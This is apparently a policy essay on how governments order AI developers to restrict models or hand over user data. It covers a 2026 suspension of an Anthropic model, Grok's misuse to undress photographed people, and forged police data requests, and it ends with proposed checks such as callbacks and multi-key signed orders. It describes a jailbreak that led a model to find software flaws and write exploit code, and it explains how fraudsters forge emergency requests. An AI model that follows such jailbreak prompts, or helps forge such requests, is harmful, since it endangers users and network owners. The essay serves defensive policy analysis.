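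The European form has no expiry date because a beheading video will be just as unacceptable in a month. The danger from a model changes as the developer repairs it and as rivals catch up, so an order that was right in June may be pointless by August. An expiry date alone may not be enough, because officials can keep renewing the order. The order should therefore state a test for lifting the restriction early and require fresh findings for any renewal.

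Officials will sometimes have a good reason to withhold facts, for example to protect an informant. The regulation on terrorist content allows authorities to keep an order secret from the user who posted the material, for six weeks and then six more, but the provider still receives the reasons. An AI authority could similarly withhold sensitive evidence from the public but share it in an annex with a few of the developer's staff, including the engineers who have to fix the problem. These staff could hold security clearances if necessary.

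### Orders already made against AI services

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to stop a major chatbot. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It cited the lack of a legal basis for training on people's data, missing age checks and a recent leak of users' data. The authority's president signed the order alone, under an urgency rule that required the full board to ratify it. ChatGPT can't answer anyone without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked the service in Italy almost at once.

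In April the authority published a list of conditions, including a notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data, a way for people to object and an age check for Italian users. OpenAI met enough of them to restore ChatGPT on April 28, about four weeks after the order. The order was broad because it shut down the whole service over problems with data handling, but it applied only in Italy and OpenAI soon knew what would end it. The order Anthropic faced in June 2026 was not limited to one country, and Anthropic did not soon know what would end it.

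The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On January 28, 2025, it asked the company what personal data it collected and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order could not stop people in Italy from running their own copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, because the company had published the weights ten days earlier.

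The demands over Grok in early 2026 concerned a single capability. Users of X had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses, and the results often appeared publicly beneath the original post. On January 2, India's ministry gave X a 72-hour deadline. According to Indian officials, X admitted lapses, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Those steps dealt with images that Grok had already made, but did not stop it from making more.

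Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely on January 10 and 11. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after assurances from X about new safeguards. Meanwhile, the company changed the product in stages. On January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so the main change was that people had to pay for the same feature. On January 14 it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. California's letter, with its five-day deadline, arrived two days later.

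It is impossible to say which government brought about the change, because several were pressing X at once and the British regulator had also opened an investigation. The change was also incomplete, since Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement found that it still produced sexualised images of real people in most of their attempts, even when told that the person had not consented. A company's statement that it has installed a filter is therefore weak evidence of compliance. The order should define success by a test that the authority can repeat, such as a given refusal rate on prompts the developer hasn't seen.

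### A ladder of measures

An authority can choose among four measures, from narrow to broad: block one capability, limit how fast people can use the model, restrict it to vetted users, or suspend it.

Blocking a single capability suits a danger that officials can describe precisely, such as the use of a model to undress real people in photographs. The model's other capabilities stay available. The filter that blocks the capability will miss some reworded requests and catch some harmless ones, as Anthropic's filter caught routine coding.

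A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in an hour or a day. Developers can usually apply one quickly. It helps when harm depends on volume. Copying a model by distillation, for example, takes a huge number of requests, as does searching thousands of programs for weaknesses. But a limit is useless if a single answer does the damage, as with a recipe for a nerve agent. Attackers can also get around it by spreading their requests over many accounts.

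Restricting a model to vetted users is appropriate when defenders and attackers use the same ability, so that a filter would block both. The June 26 letter on Mythos 5 did this, authorising what Mayer Brown calls "specific trusted partners". The authority needs someone to maintain a list of approved users, which may leave out a small hospital or a lone security researcher. Requiring a subscription, as with Grok, is a weak version that fails because the developer learns that users can pay, but not what they intend to do. Even good vetting won't stop misuse by a corrupt employee or a thief with a partner's password.

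Suspension stops every use through the developer, good or bad. It is justified when officials cannot yet separate the dangerous uses from the rest, or when a single use could be catastrophic and no filter is reliable enough.

In an emergency, the narrowest measure is often the slowest to put in place, so starting with it can be a mistake. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in under five hours but needed more than two weeks to build and agree on the filter that let it return. Officials who don't yet know how far a danger extends can reasonably begin with a suspension if it expires after a day or two and the order names the narrower measure that will replace it. The developer then has a strong reason to finish the narrower measure, and officials have to justify any extension.

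### The June order, redrafted

Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, as Reuters reported in the Miami Herald (2026), while the immediate worry, as Just Security notes, was the jailbreak. Putting the two together, the danger was that a hostile intelligence service would use the jailbreak to find and exploit software flaws. An order fitted to that danger could have contained these terms:

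1. *Legal basis.* Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. This is a binding order.
2. *Facts.* Researchers have found that the attached prompts get Claude Fable 5 to identify security flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploits one. The department has repeated the result. It believes that the services listed in Annex A will use the method, for the reasons given there.
3. *Models.* Any version of Fable 5 that answers the attached prompts, on every product and cloud platform. Mythos 5 only as stated in terms 4(a) and 4(c).
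4. *Measures.* (a) From 8 p.m. Eastern time today, Anthropic needs a licence to supply either model to the services in Annex A, or to any account that it has reason to believe acts for them. (b) From 8 p.m. tomorrow, it needs a licence to let users abroad analyse code with Fable 5, unless it blocks the attached prompts or sends them to a weaker model. (c) From 8 p.m. today, it needs a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the partner organisations in Annex B, whose links to those services the department is investigating.
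5. *Other users.* Everyone else keeps access. Anthropic need not check anyone's nationality.
6. *Errors.* If Anthropic cannot carry out a measure, it will tell the contact within two hours and propose a substitute.
7. *Expiry.* The order ends after seven days. Term 4(b) ends sooner if government testers find that a filter stops 99% of attempts in an agreed test. The department may renew the order only on new written findings.
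8. *Challenge.* Anthropic may object to a named official who took no part in the decision and who will answer within 72 hours. It may also go to court.
9. *Contact.* A named official, available day and night on a number in the department's public directory.

Most of the order depends on facts that Anthropic can check. It can compare accounts with a list, look for suspicious payment details or connections, and test a filter against known prompts. Anthropic would probably apply the filter to all users, since that is simpler than applying it only abroad. If Anthropic needed longer than a day, it could suspend code analysis in Fable 5, and students and hospital administrators could still use the model to write letters and summarise documents.

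The redraft does not fix the legal weakness of the original. Terms 4(a) and 4(b) both still assume that using a hosted model can be an export. Term 4(b) is also difficult to fit within a power over "specific exports", and a cautious official could explicitly make it a request instead. Term 4(a) is sounder because it names the users whom the regulation is about.

The narrower order would also leave Fable 5 available to an intelligence officer using a stolen American account, or to a front company that nobody had listed. The full shutdown excluded both, though a strict ban on foreign nationals would also have missed an American front man. The filter would stop the reported prompts and close variations, but not a different jailbreak discovered the following week. There would be no filter for the first day, so anyone who already knew the method could keep using it. The filter also wouldn't prevent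 a hostile intelligence service that had escaped the account checks from using the model for ordinary work, such as translating intercepted messages.

Officials have not published the evidence needed to judge whether those gaps were tolerable. Anthropic's tests suggest that the gaps would have mattered little, because weaker models that remained on sale could do what the jailbreak allowed. But Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China was already using the method, which suggests that the gaps would have mattered. If officials had good evidence of that, and Anthropic could not identify the accounts, a total suspension for two or three days would have been defensible, and officials should have set out the evidence under term 2.

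## Demands for user data, and how fake ones have succeeded

Investigators ask AI developers for user data far more often than ministers order them to take a model offline. Criminals have faked such data requests since at least 2021, and several technology companies have handed over customers' data in response. These frauds are the best available evidence of how a false order might get past an AI developer.

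### What developers hold

OpenAI and Anthropic divide user data into content and non-content because American law protects the two differently. Content is what a user types or uploads and the model's replies. Non-content is information about the account, including the user's name, email address and payment details. A conversation usually reveals more, but account records can be just as useful to an investigator, a stalker or an extortionist, because a card number may connect an anonymous-looking account to a real person.

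Developers also hold model weights. Investigators could seek a copy with a subpoena or a warrant, as they could any other company property. It is hard to imagine how getting a copy could help police save a life within the hour, so a developer should be suspicious of any urgent demand for weights.

### How US authorities obtain user data

The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids companies that carry, store or process the public's communications from giving those communications to the government, with some exceptions, and sets out how investigators can compel disclosure. Although the Act predates chatbots, OpenAI and Anthropic both cite it when explaining how they handle requests. Mir and Mackey (2025) point out in *How Cops Can Get Your Private Online Data* that state laws give police further powers.

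| Route | Who approves it | What it usually reaches | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, a grand jury or an agency | Basic account records | Yes, unless a court sets it aside |
| Court order | A judge, on specific facts showing that the data matters to a criminal investigation | Fuller account records, such as logs of use | Yes, unless a court sets it aside |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Conversations and files | Yes |
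| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Limited information about who a user is | Yes, unless a court sets it aside |
| Emergency disclosure | Nobody outside the company | Records and conversations that relate to the emergency | No |

The government can also obtain both kinds of data under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has its own secret court.

Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets a company give a user's communications to a governmental entity in an emergency. The company must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, and that the danger "requires disclosure without delay". It may disclose only communications relating to the emergency, so a request for everything a user has ever typed should normally fail. A parallel clause in the Government Publishing Office's edition covers account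 records.

This legal test depends on what the company believes, so a company that honestly believed an impostor has probably not broken section 2702, and the user may have little claim under it. The company may still have broken other privacy laws.

The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, so the exception for communications does not clearly cover a police force abroad. Account records have less protection. Even without an emergency, a company may give them to anyone "other than a governmental entity", which, read literally, includes foreign police.

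Congress receives only a partial count of emergency disclosures. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, the Attorney General must report each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from in this way, but need not report disclosures to city or foreign police.

### How many requests developers receive

| Requests received | OpenAI, July–December 2024 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
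|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

The earliest column comes from OpenAI's report for that period, and the 2026 figures are from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. When Anthropic updated its Transparency Hub on July 23, 2026, its latest published report covered late 2025. Requests to OpenAI for account records rose almost elevenfold in eighteen months. The numbers are still small compared with those of older companies. Google received 28,622 subpoenas for user data in the first half of 2025, according to Trujillo (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

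In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and 146 of the 224 non-content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and for seven of the 20 others. It also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. Both companies report national security demands only as ranges, which were 0 to 249 for OpenAI in that half-year and 0 to 99 for Anthropic in the whole of 2024.

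OpenAI does not explain why it disclosed no data in response to nine emergency requests. Its reviewers may have been strict, the police may have left out required details, or some of the requests may have been fake. Neither company publishes the number of forgeries it has caught. That number would help other developers judge how suspicious to be.

### The 2025 order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can order a developer to keep user data that its own retention rules would delete, which leaves more data for a demand to obtain. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. She was handling copyright claims by the New York Times and other publishers, who wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but the order required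 it to keep those chats too.

OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Some business and education customers were exempt. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, although OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

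Unlike an emergency directive, this was a civil order issued by a judge in open litigation, and OpenAI had no reason to doubt that it was genuine. But it made any later mistake with user data potentially more serious, because for more than four months, conversations that users had deleted, including any about a divorce or a diagnosis, could still be disclosed under a warrant or to a convincing impostor. The order was also far broader than an ordinary preservation request from police, which names particular accounts.

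OpenAI now has a separate procedure for civil lawyers who request user data. On its instructions page for them (OpenAI, 2026), the company promises to notify users before it discloses anything, where the law allows and notice is appropriate. In an emergency, police can receive the data before the user learns of the request.

### Why emergency requests are the weak point

Police can use an emergency request to get a suspect's conversations immediately and without a judge's approval. A subpoena does not need a judge's approval either, but it covers only account records and leaves time for a lawyer to read it. With an emergency request, the company's staff have to decide alone, at any hour, whether the danger is real and whether the person asking is a police officer.

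They also have to do this for tens of thousands of law enforcement agencies worldwide, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (2022), which reprints a Bloomberg investigation. Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a former Homeland Security official, told Bloomberg that the agencies have no central system for submitting requests and that each one handles them differently. A reviewer in California cannot be expected to know what a letter from a small Portuguese or Brazilian police station looks like.

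Companies ask for details before disclosing user data. Google requires a sworn officer to complete a form, identify the account and explain how the data might prevent harm. OpenAI asks for much the same, plus the officer's name and contact details and the period the request covers. These requirements help reviewers reject vague or excessive requests. They are less effective against fraud, because an impostor can easily invent an emergency.

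People would also die if companies refused every doubtful request. Allison Nixon, chief research officer of the security firm Unit 221B, said that in every case where a company was deceived, "there was a person trying to do the right thing". She said the teams handling these requests had often saved lives because the law let them respond quickly.

Even a small share of forgeries matters when a company receives many requests. Meta received 21,700 emergency requests in the first half of 2021, about 120 a day, and provided some data for 77% of them. Nobody has published the share that were forged. If it was one in 500, Meta received about 43 forgeries in six months, and if those succeeded as often as the rest, about 33 produced data. At the same rate, OpenAI, which received 28 emergency requests in six months, would see a forgery roughly once in nine years. OpenAI's rate could be higher, though,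 because criminals choose their targets and could find private conversations with a chatbot more valuable than a phone number. A team that handles about one emergency request a week also gets little practice at checking them.

### The documented frauds

Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged requests in mid-2021, according to three people who spoke to Bloomberg. The requests were part of a campaign against many technology companies that began as early as January 2021. Investigators suspected members of a group called Recursion Team, some of whom later joined the better-known group Lapsus$. One person familiar with the inquiry said the hackers used the information for harassment, and all three of Bloomberg's sources thought its main use might be financial fraud.

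Apple responded by citing its guidelines, which allow it to contact a requester's supervisor. Meta said it had blocked the compromised accounts and was working with the police. The social media company Discord confirmed that it had also fulfilled a forged request. Its staff had verified that the message came from a genuine police account, but a criminal had taken over that account.

American prosecutors later described similar methods in a case against Sagar Steven Singh and Nicholas Ceraolo, two members of a group called ViLE, which collected people's personal details and demanded payment to keep them off a public website. The Justice Department said members had sent social media companies forged police requests, often pretending that someone was about to die. Singh and Ceraolo had also used an officer's stolen password to enter a federal intelligence portal, and Singh used what he found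 to threaten a victim's family. The Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft* reports that a judge sentenced Singh to 27 months in prison and Ceraolo to 25 in 2025. They were convicted of conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and of identity theft, so the court did not have to decide how many forged requests the group had sent or how many had worked.

Impostors have also tried to deceive the government. Anton Iagounov, a Californian, sent the Defense Department fake investigative documents in the name of a fictitious federal agent. After a trial, he was sentenced to two years and three months for impersonating a federal officer, according to another Justice Department announcement.

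The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies dated November 4, describes criminals selling access to government email accounts for use in this fraud. One seller claimed to control accounts in more than 25 countries, and another offered $100 lessons in making false requests. The FBI did not say it had confirmed these claims, but it did confirm with PayPal that the company had received and refused a false request for help under a treaty between governments, with a case number and a story about child trafficking.

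The FBI told reviewers to look for several warning signs:

- pressure to skip the usual checks because someone will suffer or die;
- signatures or logos that somebody appears to have altered or pasted in;
- legal references that do not fit the country, such as American statutory wording in a foreign request;
- a foreign police force that attaches an American subpoena.

These signs will expose a careless forger, but they are less useful when the criminal has a real officer's account and can copy genuine documents from it. Companies cannot secure those accounts themselves. The FBI also urged police departments and governments around the world to protect their email better (Krebs on Security, 2024).

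Many companies have moved requests from email to online portals, where an agency must register first. In September 2025 Google confirmed that criminals had created an account in its portal for police. Paganini (2025), in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*, reports that Google shut the account down after a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters boasted that it had access. Google said that nobody had used the account to make a request and that no data had leaked. According to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*, the case still raised doubts about how Google approved new accounts. A portal keeps out impostors only if the company vets new accounts well, and a reviewer may trust a request more because it arrived through one.

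In the most recent large case, Revolut, a British financial company with more than 80 million customers, admitted in September 2026 that it had given customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a real government email account. *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026) describes the messages as emergency data requests and says the targets appear to have been wealthy people, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. The alleged perpetrators posted images online that pointed to an Italian government address, though Revolut did not name the agency. They said they wanted payment to keep the data private.

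About 680 Revolut customers in several European countries had their data exposed, according to a source quoted in Euronews' *Hackers impersonating government agency hit Revolut customers in the UK* (2026). The data included passport copies, bank statements and the selfies customers take to prove their identity. One victim, Marc Zeller, complained that Revolut had just told him to supply a lot of personal data or lose his account.

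International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026) adds that the email passed the technical checks on its domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. Such checks show that a message came through the agency's own mail system, but not who sent it. Someone had exploited that limitation to deceive Discord five years earlier.

None of these frauds is known to have exposed anyone's conversations with a chatbot. Meta and Google develop AI models, but Meta gave away basic subscriber details, and the criminals got no data through their account at Google. This is weak reassurance, because Apple and Meta had far more practice with emergency requests than OpenAI or Anthropic has now and still fell for fake ones, and their 2021 disclosures became public only in March 2022.

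### Cloned voices

A phone call is no longer good evidence of who is calling. On May 15, 2025, the FBI announced that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials and their contacts. The impostors tried to build trust before getting into the target's personal accounts.

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported a State Department warning about someone who had used a cloned voice to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

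The FBI updated its warning on December 19, 2025. It now had evidence of such impersonations going back to 2023, and criminals had posed as White House and cabinet-level officials and members of Congress, according to National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). The impostors moved their targets to encrypted messaging apps and talked about current events or policy. They sought sensitive information, the names of other contacts and in some cases money, according to Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns*.

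Neither warning mentions an order to a company, but the impostors posed as the kind of official who would plausibly phone an AI developer in an emergency. In June 2026 a cabinet secretary, Lutnick, phoned Amodei to say a letter was coming. A familiar voice would not prove that such a letter was real, because criminals had by then been imitating officials' voices for at least a year.

### How a fake suspension order would differ

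The FBI warnings, prosecutions and press reports on these frauds describe no fake suspension order sent to an AI developer. Someone may still have tried, since a developer that caught a fake order would have little reason to announce it and might not want to give others the idea.

A forged suspension order is also less useful to criminals who steal data, because it gives them nothing to sell. A rival could forge one to win customers while a popular model was offline, although a large competitor would risk prosecution for what might be a few hours of extra business. Members of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published a screenshot of their Google account, which suggests that some hackers want attention as much as money. Switching off Claude or ChatGPT would attract a lot of it.

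A speculator could profit from even a brief shutdown by betting beforehand against the shares of the developer or its investors. Markets have already reacted to a forged government decision. In January 2024, hackers took over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and announced that it had approved funds that hold Bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the commission disowned the post. The correction came within half an hour, but anyone who had traded on the post had already made or lost money by then. A court later sentenced one of the participants to 14 months in prison.

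Companies use models such as Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their networks. A hostile state might fake a suspension order to put such a model out of action for a few hours while it broke into those networks. This is the most dangerous of the possible motives, because the damage could outlast the suspension by years.

A false order against a model like Fable 5 could also interrupt the work of hundreds of millions of people, whereas the Revolut fraud exposed about 680.

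People would notice a suspension almost at once, while a victim of data fraud may not learn of it for months. On June 12, users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Eastern time, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) appeared at 11:18 p.m. If the letter had been forged, the Commerce Department could have read about it that night and denied sending it.

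However, people would discover a false order quickly only if it were broad. If a developer received a false order to suspend a single security company's account, only that company would notice, and it might assume it had broken the developer's rules. A false order to restrict outputs could last even longer, since users are accustomed to refusals.

Tens of thousands of police forces can ask for user data, but only a few bodies could plausibly order a leading model offline. A developer's lawyers can know all of those bodies, which would help them spot a fake suspension order. But developers handle data requests every week and have almost never received a suspension order, so they have little sense of what a normal one looks like.

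The demand of June 2026, the one well-known example, was real, but as Anthropic's side describes it, it combined a short deadline with threats and few facts, much as a fraud would. If officials send genuine orders that look like frauds, developers become more likely to obey fake ones.

Developers' published rules are also less strict about suspensions than about user data. OpenAI's policy requires government requests for user data to go through an online portal run by a company called Kodex. Its closest equivalent to a rule on suspensions covers demands to remove or restrict content, which must come in writing from an official government email address and explain their legal basis. OpenAI would still assess that basis before acting, but an email from the account used to deceive Revolut would meet the address requirement.

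## Checking that an order is genuine

The people who deceived Discord and Revolut wrote from real government email accounts, so checking the sender's address could not have exposed them. A stronger check requires an impostor to control something else too, such as the agency's telephone, a listed official's account or a secret key. Stronger checks take more preparation, most of which must happen before the first order arrives.

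### Calling back

The simplest check is to phone the issuing authority on a number the developer already has, since an impostor would print their own number in the order. The developer has to place the call itself, because an incoming caller can fake both a voice and the number on the screen. A callback exposes a forged letterhead and usually a hijacked email account, because the hijacker rarely controls the agency's telephones too.

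The person who answers the developer's call has to confirm the text of the order. Suppose a ministry orders the suspension of Mythos 5, and someone who has broken into its email changes the name to Fable 5 before the order reaches the developer. If the developer asks only whether the ministry sent an order that night, the duty officer will truthfully say yes. To catch the change, each side can compute the hash of its own copy of the file and read the first 20 characters of the hash aloud.

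Calling the issuing office back to confirm an order fails if nobody collected the number in advance, if the office is closed, or if the person who answers vouches for a colleague without checking the order. Criminals sometimes persuade a phone company to move a victim's mobile number to their own handset, so calling a staffed duty desk is safer than calling a minister's mobile. The developer should also speak to someone other than the sender, because a rogue official who wrote the order could confirm it himself.

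### Registers and portals

A register of authorised officials lists who may give which kind of order and how to reach them. A developer can use it to detect invented officials and real ones who act outside their job, such as a tax inspector who demands a model's suspension. The register does not show that a message came from the listed official. Attackers may also try to change the register, so the developer should treat a message announcing the ministry's new telephone number with as much suspicion as an order, and confirm it by calling the old number.

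A portal accepts orders only from officials who have logged in to an approved account, which stops an impostor who has only a convincing email. It fails if the operator approves the wrong people, as Google did when criminals opened an account in its portal for police, or if someone steals a real officer's password. A physical security key, a small device the officer needs to log in, makes a stolen password much less useful.

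A company that runs its own portal has to vet officers from tens of thousands of agencies. If a government runs the portal, it vets its own staff, whom it already knows, and the company only has to recognise the government's system. Suspension orders are easier to verify because few bodies could plausibly issue one. Lawyers for those bodies and for the developers could meet and exchange telephone numbers and public keys in an afternoon.

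### Signed orders with a time stamp and serial number

A digital signature exposes any change to an order, but it does not stop someone from resending a genuine one. Suppose the Commerce Department signs a suspension order on Monday and lifts it on Friday. Anyone who kept the file could send it again on Saturday, and the signature would still be valid. If each order has a serial number, the developer's software can detect that it has already carried out the order. If the numbers are consecutive, a developer that receives number 7 after number 5 can also tell that number 6 is missing and ask about it.

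A time stamp is a signed statement from a separate service that the order existed at a given moment. If the department signs an order on Monday and someone steals its key on Wednesday, the time stamp lets the department disown everything signed after the theft without cancelling Monday's order. Without an independent time stamp, the thief could set a computer's clock back to Monday and make a forged order look as if it was signed before the theft.

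On receiving a signed order, the developer's software should:

1. verify the signature with the public key on file for that authority;
2. confirm that the key's certificate, the electronic document linking the key to an office, is still in force;
3. check the time stamp and the order's expiry date;
4. compare the serial number with those of earlier orders;
5. confirm that this office may give this kind of order.

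Checking a digital signature takes seconds at any hour, so a signed order can be quicker to verify than an unsigned one. But a valid signature does not show that the official told the truth or signed willingly.

### Requiring more than one key

Someone who steals an authority's only key can sign orders that pass all those tests. To prevent this, a government could give three officials a separate key each and make an order valid only if at least two of them sign it.

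The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that, at the moment someone wants to forge an order, each key has a 1% chance of being in a thief's hands. Each key-holder also has a 5% chance of being unreachable when the government needs a genuine order. If these events are independent, the chance that a thief has at least two keys is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The chance that at least two holders are unreachable, so that the government cannot issue an order, is

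3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

| Approval rule | A thief can forge an order | The government cannot issue one |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two holders | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Requiring any two of three key holders to confirm an order makes forgery less likely than relying on a single holder, and also makes it less likely that an unreachable official will block a genuine order. Requiring all three would make forgery rarer still, but one official on a long flight could then block a genuine order.

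Real thefts and absences are seldom independent. The three officials may use the same email system or brand of security device, so one break-in could expose all their keys. Suppose each key still has a 1% chance of being stolen, but a tenth of that risk comes from a single event that exposes all three. The chance of forgery rises to about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure. If half the risk is shared, the chance is about 0.5%, so requiring a second signature only halves the original risk. Similarly, if one percentage point of the 5% chance of absence comes from something that affects all three officials, such as a power cut or an evacuation, the chance that the government cannot act doubles to about 1.5%.

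The key-holders should work in different departments and buildings and use devices from different makers, which makes it harder to steal two keys. This separation won't stop a false order if they all rely on the same false briefing, or if the second signs because the first already has.

### Stolen keys and broken channels

An authority can keep its signing key inside a device that signs files without revealing the key, which stops a thief from copying it. Someone who steals the device and its PIN can still sign false orders, as can malicious software on the official's computer.

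When an authority learns of a theft, it has the certificate revoked, and the issuer publishes a notice that the certificate is no longer valid. The developer has to check these notices each time it verifies an order. If it cannot reach them, it should phone the authority, because an attacker may have blocked the connection. Until someone discovers the theft, forged orders pass every automatic test. A callback can catch many of these forgeries, so a developer has good reason to phone even about a signed order if the order would take a leading model offline.

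One key-holder should be able to revoke a key alone, even if an order needs two signatures. Delaying genuine orders through a mistaken revocation is less harmful than leaving a thief able to issue false ones. But an attacker who revoked two of the three keys would stop all orders, so the authority needs spare keys that it can bring into use the same day. After even one revocation, both remaining holders must sign, and the chance of failure in the illustration above rises from 0.7% to 9.75%.

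A portal can fail just when officials need it, perhaps because someone attacked it to push everybody onto a weaker method. The developer can still verify a signed order that arrives by ordinary email or on a memory stick, provided it has its own copy of the public keys and a recent list of revocations. For unsigned orders, the two sides should agree in advance on another way to check them, such as a callback to a duty desk and a second confirmation from another office. The authority can repeat the order through the normal channel once it works again.

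### The EU's system for electronic evidence

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), combines most of these methods. Since August 18, 2026, authorities investigating a crime in one member state have been able to demand stored data directly from a company's office or legal representative in another. The regulation cannot be used to suspend a model. It probably covers demands for data from chatbots that keep users' conversations and files, though a developer could argue that its service falls outside the rules because storage is not an essential part of it.

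The regulation sets a higher standard of approval for more revealing data.

| Demand | Who must issue or approve it | May police act first in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Account records, or IP addresses sought only to identify a user | A judge or prosecutor | Yes, with approval sought within 48 hours |
| An order to preserve data without handing it over | A judge or prosecutor | Yes, with approval sought within 48 hours |
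| Conversations, and records of when and how someone used the service | A judge | No |

The emergency exception applies only if police cannot get a judge's or prosecutor's approval in time and could act without it in a similar domestic case. If the judge or prosecutor later refuses, the police must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. This after-the-fact validation is limited because officers cannot forget what they have read. The European Parliament and Council excluded conversations from the exception. American police can obtain a conversation in an emergency without a judge if the company agrees, so a forger there only has to impersonate a police officer.

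The company receives a standard certificate instead of the order. It names the issuing authority, the user, the kind of data, the period and the relevant criminal law, and in an emergency it must explain the urgency. The authority that issued or approved the order signs the certificate. Because the form is standard, a reviewer in Dublin doesn't have to learn what a court letter looks like in every member state. But a forger also has only one form to copy, so the signature matters more than the layout when checking that a certificate is genuine.

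The certificate leaves out the summary of the case and the reasons the order is necessary and proportionate. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) warn in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* that providers may therefore be unable to see factual or legal defects. Providers can establish that a court sent the certificate but must largely trust the court about the rest.

The certificates are meant to travel through a network of national computer systems. A document that needs a signature must have a qualified electronic signature or seal, which relies on a digital certificate from a company under official supervision. A signature belongs to a person, whereas a seal belongs to an organisation and shows which court sent the document without identifying the clerk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) adds proof of sending and receipt, checks on the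 identity of connected systems, and a central database of authorities and companies. Only public authorities are guaranteed access to that database, but companies can consult the list of competent authorities that the e-Evidence Regulation requires the Commission to publish.

The normal deadline is ten days. In an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to infrastructure on which lives depend, it is eight hours. Within that time, a company must confirm that the certificate is authentic and complete, find the data and identify any conflict with foreign law (Bird & Bird, *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*, Conventus Law). Such a conflict can be serious for American companies, because the US Stored Communications Act may forbid a provider to hand over communications even in response to a valid European order (Judge-Raza, *EU e-Evidence*, 2026).

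If a certificate is incomplete or contains manifest errors, the company can ask for clarification, and the deadline stops until it gets an answer. The regulation does not mention suspected forgery as a reason to ask, but a missing or invalid signature should count as one of these defects. A company that pauses to check a suspicious certificate risks little, because it can be fined (up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover) only after an authority in the country where it receives orders has recognised the order and told the company to comply. That authority may refuse to enforce an order that no competent body issued or approved.

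The company's position is less clear if it obeys a forgery. The regulation protects providers from liability for harm to users that results solely from good-faith compliance with a certificate, but a forged certificate is arguably not a certificate, so the protection may not apply.

### An unfinished rollout

Many governments were not ready in August. About a week before the start date, Bird & Bird counted eleven member states with the necessary national laws, six with drafts and ten with nothing public. The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026) reports that Portugal published its law on August 20 and gave providers six months to appoint someone to receive orders. The Commission's informal view is that a provider cannot yet receive these orders if it cannot appoint someone because its country has no such law.

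The technology was late too. In June, EuroISPA's *e-Evidence Regulation* (2026), a statement from an association of European internet providers, asked for a grace period and estimated that companies need at least 18 months from confirmed specifications to build their side. By mid-November, Handsche (2026), in *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*, was still warning network operators that orders might arrive before the rollout was complete. (A prosecutor acting alone can demand only account and identifying data; a judge has to approve anything more.)

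If the network is unavailable, the authority must use another route that is swift, secure and reliable and lets the recipient establish that the document is genuine. The deadline still applies. Forgers can exploit this because, for now, a company may receive a genuine certificate by an unfamiliar route, from a court it has never dealt with, and have eight hours to respond. The regulation explicitly requires a qualified signature on documents sent through the network. Its rule on substitute routes does not repeat the requirement, but a company should still ask for a qualified signature.

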